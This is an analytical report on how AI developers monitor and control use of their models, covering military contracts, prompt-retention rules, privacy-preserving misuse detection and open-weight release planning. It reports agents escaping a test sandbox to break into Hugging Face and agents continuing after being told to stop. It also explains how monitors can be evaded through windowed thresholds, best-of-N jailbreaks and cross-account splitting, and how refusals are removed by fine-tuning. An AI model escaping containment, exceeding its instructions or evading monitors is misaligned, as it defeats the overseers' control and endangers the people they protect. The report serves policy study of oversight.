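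| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Classifiers that OpenAI runs |
| Changes after deployment | A new model, once the Pentagon has tested and approved it | OpenAI can update the classifiers |
| Developer's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers take part |
| Basis for the account | Facts that the Pentagon did not dispute in court | OpenAI's own description |

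In his memo, Michael feared a supplier that could change its system during an operation. Anthropic could not do that. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards and can update part of them, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" that Anthropic refused. This suggests that the department minds a developer's access less than a disagreement over how the department may use the model. A developer that wants to see more may first have to agree with the department on the limits of that use.

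### What would test OpenAI's claim

When OpenAI announced the agreement, Claude Gov was still the only model running on classified networks and OpenAI's was not yet ready, according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. OpenAI therefore had no deployed model there to verify, and the claim was a prediction about how a design would work.

A classifier's usefulness depends on what it can detect. The contract forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and on March 2 the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data. A classifier might detect a thousand requests to profile named people, but it would have difficulty determining whether those people were Americans, what legal authority the analyst had, or what anyone intended.

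The limit on weapons is even harder to check. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. To check compliance, OpenAI would have to know which rule applied to a given weapon and whether a person had made the decision, and the prompts might not include either fact. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. The cloud-only restriction is a real barrier for weapons that must work without a connection, but a weaker one for weapons that stay connected to a data centre.

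Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps, because they can ask what a request is for. But they will know most about their own projects, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling the colleagues who write the safety plan. OpenAI quotes the contract only on the limits on use and describes the monitoring in its own words. It does not say who receives an alert, or whether the contract gives OpenAI a right to the underlying records.

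*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They cover agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 to build prototypes, and later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted. One contract reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

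All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for two-way exchange of data between the Pentagon and the company. This slightly supports OpenAI's claim, since it shows that the Pentagon was willing to put such an exchange in writing. But Anthropic's agreement had one too, and Anthropic still could not see the prompts or the risk scores. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners, so the provision may never have applied to it. Either way, a developer can have an information-sharing provision and still learn nothing about how the military uses its model.

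*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes another document in the release, an updated OpenAI contract with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the clause comes from an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

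OpenAI's account may well be correct. Even so, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, and user complaints create pressure for the same change. If outsiders cannot establish which text the two parties signed, they are unlikely to be able to tell from documents alone whether anyone has crossed the limits.

Better evidence would include the number of alerts from OpenAI's classifiers, what happened to those alerts, and any case in which the Pentagon changed its conduct as a result. OpenAI provided none of this when it announced the agreement. Reporting laws may not help much. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

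An inspector with a security clearance, employed by neither party, could test the claim without publishing any prompts. They could plant 100 forbidden requests in the ordinary traffic, some obvious and some that depend on facts outside the prompt, and count how many OpenAI's staff noticed. If the staff caught most of the obvious ones and hardly any of the rest, OpenAI's planners would know which limits they could verify and which they were taking on trust.

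## Can misuse be detected if customers' prompts are not kept?

A bank that buys access to Claude or GPT should be easier to monitor than the Pentagon, because every prompt passes through computers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Under zero data retention (ZDR), however, automatic checks can examine each prompt only as it passes through, and nobody can later compare prompts sent at different times. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it needed to make such comparisons for its strongest models, and it spent much of the rest of the year looking for a way to do so that its customers would accept.

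### What a single request leaves out

A guest who dislikes writing might well ask a model for a cheerful review of a small hotel, with a line about the breakfast. If someone uses one account to request 300 reviews of the same hotel, each in the voice of a different invented guest, they are committing fraud, even though each request reads just like the honest guest's.

A checker that keeps nothing from earlier requests cannot combine weak evidence across them. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a forger, and a forger's request is twice as likely as an ordinary customer's to look suspicious. After one suspicious request, the chance that the account belongs to a forger is about 1 in 5,000, far too low to act on. Each further suspicious request doubles the odds, so ten in a row bring the chance to about 1 in 11, and twenty bring it to 99%. A checker that keeps nothing starts again from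 1 in 10,000 with each request, so its estimate never rises above about 1 in 5,000.

In practice, evidence of misuse builds up more slowly, because an honest customer's requests also resemble each other. For example, a company that trains software to spot fake reviews might ask the AI for hundreds of them. Someone therefore has to examine an account before penalizing it.

Developers worry about serious misuse that is spread over several prompts or conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to try to get one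 past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. Harm can also build up without anyone intending it. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, may keep working after its user has told it to stop, and each step may look like part of the job.

A provider can detect some misuse without keeping any text. Best-of-N attacks set off many alerts, which the provider can count. Requests for fake hotel reviews set off no alerts, so the provider can detect them only if it kept the requests, or at least a tally of reviews per hotel. It would have kept that tally only if somebody had thought of fake hotel reviews beforehand. Stored text lets an investigator look for misuse that nobody had anticipated when the prompts came in.

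A monitor can miss misuse even when text is stored. Suppose it raises an alarm at 50 reviews of one hotel and can look back 30 days. A forger who orders one review a day never has more than 30 in that window, so he can collect 365 a year without setting off the alarm. The window still helps, because he has to stay under 50 reviews in any 30 days to avoid detection. Without it, he could order all 300 in one afternoon. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic has argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" but not for 30 days in particular. At that time, the company had also not disclosed how long a period of traffic its monitor examines.

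### How much "zero" covered

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests from other companies' software for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and once OpenAI approves them, it leaves their prompts and answers out of those logs. Some features still store data. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire, and the answer to a request that runs in the background stays on disk for about ten minutes. If the model calls a tool on another company's server, that company's rules apply to whatever the model sends.

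OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. This power is sensible, but OpenAI has to suspect a customer before using it, and the hotel forger would have given it no reason to.

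### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic instead kept everyone's data first and looked for suspects afterwards. From June 9, 2026, it required prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Fable 5 went on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the rule, which numbered six by November, and defines them as a substantial step up in capability that creates elevated risk if misused. Zero data retention remained available on older models.

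By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged them or was legally required to keep them. The rule did not affect people on its consumer plans, whose conversations it already kept.

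The retention rule mattered to businesses, including those that had deliberately bought Claude through another company, because it applied on every cloud that sold the models. According to Anthropic, the retained data stay with the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Foundry, a customer with zero retention had to open a separate subscription to use the new models.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic later summarised customers' objections as mostly contractual and legal. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its internal rules on storage and audits. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material,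 non-public information or drug-safety reports. Customers generally accepted that a person should review a flag, but wanted that person to be one of their own staff, who already had the training and clearance.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. OpenAI also conceded Anthropic's technical point, writing that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

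PSP stores the customer's prompts and answers in infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that used its own storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. An automated system then reads related interactions together and looks for patterns. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal or explain.

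A safety program has to read prompts to look for patterns in them, so the prompts must be decrypted somewhere. Customers therefore need some assurance that only the safety program can read the decrypted text. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team responsible for this kind of infrastructure, proposes two methods in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing keeps data in protected memory that the computer's owner cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outsider which program it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the safety program must change to keep up with attackers, but customers then have to trust each new version.

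### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1 Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had worked out with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable models with ZDR, but only in their own internal business applications and with the checks on each request still in place. Anthropic could withdraw this permission at any time.

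The concession is hard to reconcile with the June rule. Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, then let some customers go without it for months. Perhaps a bank's internal software is less risky than an account opened by a stranger, and a vetted customer is easy to find afterwards. But Anthropic also cited the use of stolen enterprise login details as a reason to monitor, and the thieves would be inside those same trusted accounts. Customers' anger and Anthropic's approaching stock market flotation probably contributed to the concession. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the company earned most of its revenue from businesses.

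EFS reached eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. Data is still kept for 30 days, but it is now stored in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer holds the encryption keys. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the records may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that even the customer's own staff cannot read directly.

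Anthropic's software then makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, citing an interview with Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. The software, which the cloud service runs, looks for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It is also meant to catch agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

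A suspicious pattern produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi writes that it includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Since staff cannot read the safety records directly, a customer may need its own logs to find the transcripts those numbers refer to.

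In September, Anthropic said flags went directly to customers. By the launch, Turow told Metz, Anthropic was also receiving an alert, but without access to the related data. It is less clear how much Anthropic learns from customers on other companies' clouds, where the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

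| | Anthropic's June rule, bought directly | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic's storage, for 30 days | Customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer |
| What the automated check reads | Stored prompts and answers | Stored prompts and answers, possibly the model's reasoning | Related prompts and answers |
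| What the developer receives | The flagged text | An alert and metadata, without the text | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | Customer's security team | Customer, who may share text with OpenAI |

The two companies' approaches initially differed widely. When OpenAI previewed PSP, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that they differed over evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough of the content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was willing to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic largely adopted OpenAI's arrangement.

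### When the customer reviews the flag

Both designs work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a key stolen from a bank to plan an attack, the bank has a strong reason to read the alert and cancel the key. The bank can also tell much faster than Anthropic whether unusual traffic at 3 a.m. came from a thief or from its Singapore office.

Alerts sent to the customer work worst when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Suppose the account ordering hotel reviews belongs to a marketing agency that sells them. The alert goes to the agency, whose staff mark the requests as legitimate work. The developer then has to choose between believing the agency and trusting a label such as "fraud, medium severity". Under the June rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could have opened the flagged requests and seen 300 reviews from invented guests, all praising the same breakfast.

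Suspending accounts on the label alone would be risky for the developer because of false alarms. Suppose a bank has a million sessions a month, five of which involve misuse. A monitor that catches all five and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others would produce about 105 alerts, of which about 100 are false. OpenAI's preview gave few details of how PSP would handle false positives beyond allowing customers to appeal, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse without looking at your data* observed.

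Separate storage also makes it harder to detect an attack spread across several customers. If a thief uses keys stolen from five companies, each company's cloud account holds only a fifth of the pattern, and the monitor might find nothing in any of them. Anthropic or OpenAI could compare alerts centrally, but only if the activity in at least some of the accounts looked suspicious enough to trigger one.

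### Stopping an abuser and revising the plan

Safety planners need data from the field to stop current abusers and to find out which of their assumptions are wrong. EFS and PSP preserve much of the ability to stop abusers, because the monitor still reads the text, somebody still receives the alert, and the developer can still close an account. Most of the loss in that ability involves customers who cannot safely review their own use.

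Much less of the second use remains possible. If forgers began asking for one long "travel diary" and then cutting it into 40 reviews, a developer that could read flagged conversations might notice the trick in the first case it opened and train its classifiers to recognise it. Under EFS, the developer sees only one more case in the fraud category. According to Help Net Security, it is also not allowed to train classifiers on the customer's data, so the case does not directly improve the monitor. The customer's security team might describe the trick when reporting back, if someone noticed it and had time to write it down.

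Customers' reports can show what share of the monitor's alarms are false. If customers clear 80 of 100 flagged cases, the developer knows that its threshold is too low, or that some honest activity resembles an attack. The true number of false alarms may be lower, since guilty customers will clear their own cases too. The reports don't cover misuse that the monitor missed, because those cases never reach a reviewer.

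For customers whose content it keeps in encrypted form, OpenAI may retain a sample of requests, in addition to flagged ones, for automated safety review. If that sample is random, a newer classifier could count what the older one missed without anyone reading the requests. OpenAI does not say that it uses the sample this way. Aggregate usage statistics could also help planners recover some of the information they lose when prompts are not kept.

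The June rule preserved more data to learn from, but Anthropic's reviewers could open conversations only through a controlled path, mainly after a flag, so they would still seldom have seen misuse that had not been flagged. Anthropic also deleted unflagged data after 30 days, so a planning team that met every quarter could have examined only the last month of it.

### Evidence and objections

Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it involving stolen enterprise credentials. In its best public example, from its September threat report, attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations with an AI agent that handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Someone who checked those sessions one at a time could easily have missed the connection.

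That evidence shows that misuse across sessions happens, but not how common it is among businesses with zero retention, which are mostly known companies with contracts, or how much of it a 30-day window would catch. Both companies also have products to promote. Still, the claim that checking interactions separately is no longer enough is fairly credible, because two rivals with opposite commercial interests accepted it. Anthropic adopted its rule expecting to lose business, and OpenAI agreed with the claim even though it stood to gain by calling stored data unnecessary. Gogia also accepts it, reasoning that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something.

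Evidence about misbehaving agents is more direct, but it comes from developers' own tests rather than from a bank, and testers had asked the agents to attack something. In the summer of 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Indian Express, other developers reported similar incidents. These incidents show that an agent can get past limits that its supervisors believed would hold.

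The privacy objections are also serious, and EFS answers only some of them. A company no longer has to list Anthropic as a supplier that stores its sensitive data, and no stranger reads its legal files. But some customers wanted ZDR so that no copy would exist anywhere. They now have to keep 30 days of prompts in their own cloud account, where a thief could steal them or an opponent in a lawsuit could request them. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank can do its own investigations, and probably prefers to, but a company of thirty people may have no security team.

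Keeping prompts for a limited time seems justified for models that can help with serious cyberattacks. The customer's cloud account is a reasonable place to store them when the customer is large and has no motive to hide anything. The case for letting the developer read flagged text is stronger for smaller or unknown customers, and even that limited access helps the developer a good deal.

### How far the two systems had got

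By early December 2026, EFS was still in beta and open only to eligible organisations. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately beforehand. It worked on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry was planned. According to Exame, on Anthropic's platform it covered ordinary requests to the model but did not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch jobs or Anthropic's managed agents. The gap for managed agents matters because EFS is meant partly to catch agents.

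PSP was at a similar stage. OpenAI had tested it with early customers in August and planned to roll it out more widely in September. By late November, OpenAI listed ZDR with PSP among its data controls, for customers who set up their own storage and met further technical requirements. OpenAI was also testing private inference, which Metz describes as hiding prompts and answers from the company even during processing. Under private inference, any safety check would have to run in the same sealed environment as the model.

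Neither company's announcement reports a detection rate, a false alarm rate, or an outside test of whether its system catches misuse. The customers Anthropic quotes praise their control over their data, which they are well placed to judge, but their praise is not evidence of how many attacks the monitor would find.

Without revealing any prompts, either developer could publish the share of customer-confirmed misuse cases in which no single request set off an alert. If that is most of them, the stored text is helping to detect misuse that the older checks could not. If it is hardly any, the companies are asking customers to keep 30 days of sensitive text for very little benefit, and Anthropic's planners would have reason to revisit the rule they made in June.

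## How do developers plan for models anyone can download?

Anthropic could relax its June rule in September because its models ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it published in August 2025, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger model from Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

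### What publication takes away

Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss, an open-weight model, with a GPT-4o update that flattered users and that OpenAI replaced within days. If OpenAI had published that version's weights, anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using the model indefinitely, and firms that had built products on it might never have learned of the fault.

The developer also no longer knows who runs the model or what they do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of visibility as a separate risk of release, because a developer can't trace or correct abuse it can't see. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

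Developers also lose most safeguards when they release a model for download. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that came with it, or remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have altered to remove refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its own discharge letters could cause this without noticing, and the developer would never find out.

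The developer of a hosted model can leave many decisions until after release, because it can tighten a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model if misuse rises. Once the weights are public, none of these measures affects the copies people have downloaded. The developer therefore has to work out before release what the most dangerous user could do with the model, and decide whether it can accept that for as long as copies exist.

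### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to answer the first part by attacking its own gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model further, as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best methods.

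They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, without losing general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, it practised on specialist questions with a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in student competitions. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

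OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. To answer the first, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a strong closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. To answer the second, they compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models from three Chinese developers.

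The harmful training considerably improved the model's performance in biology. On OpenAI's tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement came from web browsing and the absence of refusals, which suggests that an attacker with far less money could have achieved much of it.

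In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. None of the models, o3 included, could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. The model mostly failed because of general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

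OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

### A floor used as a ceiling

A rehearsed attack shows what one team managed to get out of a model, so the worst case is at least that bad. Treating the result as the worst case assumes that no real attacker will do better than OpenAI did. This assumption was reasonable in August 2025, because few groups had comparable training methods and those that did could have built their own model.

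The assumption gets weaker with time. The weights stay the same, but training methods, search tools and the software that lets a model carry out long tasks all improve. Wallace and colleagues say they used basic tools and fairly small training sets, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Better software might also reduce the clumsiness that held the model back in the hacking tests. If so, the cybersecurity result is likely to become outdated sooner than the biology one.

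An attacker can also combine models. They might ask a stronger closed model for the steps that look innocent and use the open one for the steps the closed model would refuse. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss by itself, and they say that combining it with other models could have raised its scores.

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The large budget in the threat model is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because only one attacker has to spend the money. The plan has to consider the most capable group that might share its work.

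The study also covers only anticipated dangers in two fields. It provides no evidence on whether gpt-oss gets drug doses wrong in discharge letters, and forecasting rare behaviour in ordinary use is a separate problem.

Still, OpenAI could update this result without user data. It has the weights, so it could repeat the attack every six months with the latest tools. If gpt-oss then crossed the High threshold, OpenAI could not recall the model but could warn the people who defend computer networks or screen orders for synthetic DNA. A plan that gave the original result an expiry date would be better than one that relied on the August 2025 figures indefinitely.

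Few other developers report running even the first test. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025 and found tests against deliberate alteration only for gpt-oss. They add that a developer may run tests without reporting them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

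### What outsiders can still count

After release, a developer has to rely on figures that other people collect. Download counts are the easiest to get. NIST (2025) reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January of that year. That is good evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't show how much the models are used. A single download may come from a student who tries the model once or a company that uses it to serve a million customers. The count also misses copies that people share privately.

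Counts of altered versions come a little closer to measuring use. By some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumber the contributions of the major American developers combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which original it descends from, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and the methods work poorly on merged models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, although common alterations often make such marks undetectable. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to upload it, so the counts leave out the versions planners would most like to know about.

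Hosting services can measure actual traffic. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models run by more than 60 companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of this traffic, spanning about two years but mostly from the last 13 months. By late 2025, open models handled about a third of it. The weekly share handled by Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens and OpenAI's processed 1.7 trillion, although OpenAI's gpt-oss was available for only the last few months of that period.

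Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had records of times, models and token counts but never saw the text. To identify the subject matter, they relied on a program that sorts about one prompt in 400 into categories such as programming or translation. They still found that creative role-play was unexpectedly popular, which is useful to a planner whose tests covered only biology and hacking.

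The sample is much too small to find rare misuse. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that OpenRouter handled 97.5 million requests to DeepSeek V3.1 in its first four weeks. If one request in a million was part of a serious attack, about 98 requests were. A sample of one in 400 would have about a one in five chance of including any of them, and the program would probably have labelled it "programming". The real chance is likely lower, because OpenRouter samples only customers who agree to it in return for a discount. None of these figures include people who run a model on their own machines.

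A developer that also sells a hosted model has another source of evidence about misuse. OpenAI, for example, can study how people misuse ChatGPT and guess that others try the same things with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of indirect monitoring, though they say it doesn't fully make up for the missing usage data. It probably works well for common fraud but poorly for misuse by people who chose an open model because nobody would be watching.

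### Government tests

Public weights let governments test a model without asking its developer. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs these tests. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording that gets around refusals. American models complied with 8%.

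CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes what was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that were plainly about hacking someone, but it refused none of ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so a company that offers GLM-5.2 as a service may have better protection. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals intact, so its test was milder in that respect than the one OpenAI had run on gpt-oss a year earlier. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

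The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute thinks its methods slightly underestimate open models. The gap helps planners estimate roughly how long defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before attackers can download something similar.

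The same month, the two bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The network had no defenders and was vulnerable by design, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. The institutes published the assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which left little time to act on it.

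Government tests can show that a model can help an attacker, but not whether any attacker has used it. To estimate harm, planners need to know both, and for open models they have far better evidence of what a model can do than of whether attackers have used it.

### The rising baseline

OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that planners should judge openness this way, by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a danger compared with existing alternatives. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, a developer that withholds its own protects nobody, and it deprives researchers of a model they can study and hospitals of one they can run without sending records elsewhere. This approach is also practical because planners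 can compare models on tests without knowing how people actually use them.

OpenAI's version of the comparison was cautious. Wallace and colleagues gave harmful training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. After ten releases, the best open model could be 20 points higher, even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

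The baseline has risen quickly. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 finished a long simulated attack once in ten tries. The networks were different, so the two results don't measure the pace exactly, but a developer that compares its next model with K3 can justify releasing a much more capable model than OpenAI could.

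Comparing a new model with existing ones can also hide how capable the existing ones already are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that on one of OpenAI's biology tests, the best models, open and closed, all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. When several models are that close to expert performance, finding that a new one is no better provides little reassurance.

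A closed model is a poor baseline for the danger of an equally capable open one, because the two can differ in cost and safeguards. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model. On the tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus $12.50, so an attacker could afford about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

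Some developers have begun to take account of this. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says it is "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities. The company also considered whether Inkling's low barriers to use, or its handling of images and sound, would make existing capabilities easier to exploit. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, and the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests. The company doesn't mention adding specialist training of the kind OpenAI used, so it probably planned for a less capable attacker than OpenAI did.

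Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This conclusion depends more on that comparison than OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss does, because OpenAI also checked its model against a fixed limit.

Defenders of the comparison can fairly point out that withholding a single model may be pointless, since one developer's restraint doesn't lower the baseline. The accumulated risk may still be unacceptable. A developer could track both the risk each model adds and the accumulated risk by comparing each new model with the best open model of the day and with the best one from a fixed date, say January 2026. In the example above, the tenth model would be two points above the best open model of the day and 20 above the best one from the fixed date. The developer might still publish it, but would have to justify the 20-point increase.

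### Stages before the weights

A developer that can learn almost nothing after publishing a model has good reason to delay publication and learn what it can first. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then let a wider group use it through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered system, in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate that doing so is safe.

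While a developer offers a model only through its own service, it has usage data that it will lose once it releases the weights, and it can still withdraw the model. Thinking Machines adds an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model through the company's service without receiving the weights. This lets the company see what people want to turn the model into, which is otherwise one of the hardest things to find out about an open model.

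Staged release works better for finding accidents and unexpected uses than attackers. Someone planning a serious crime who knows that the weights will be public in six weeks can wait. A trial period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the full release will be harmless.

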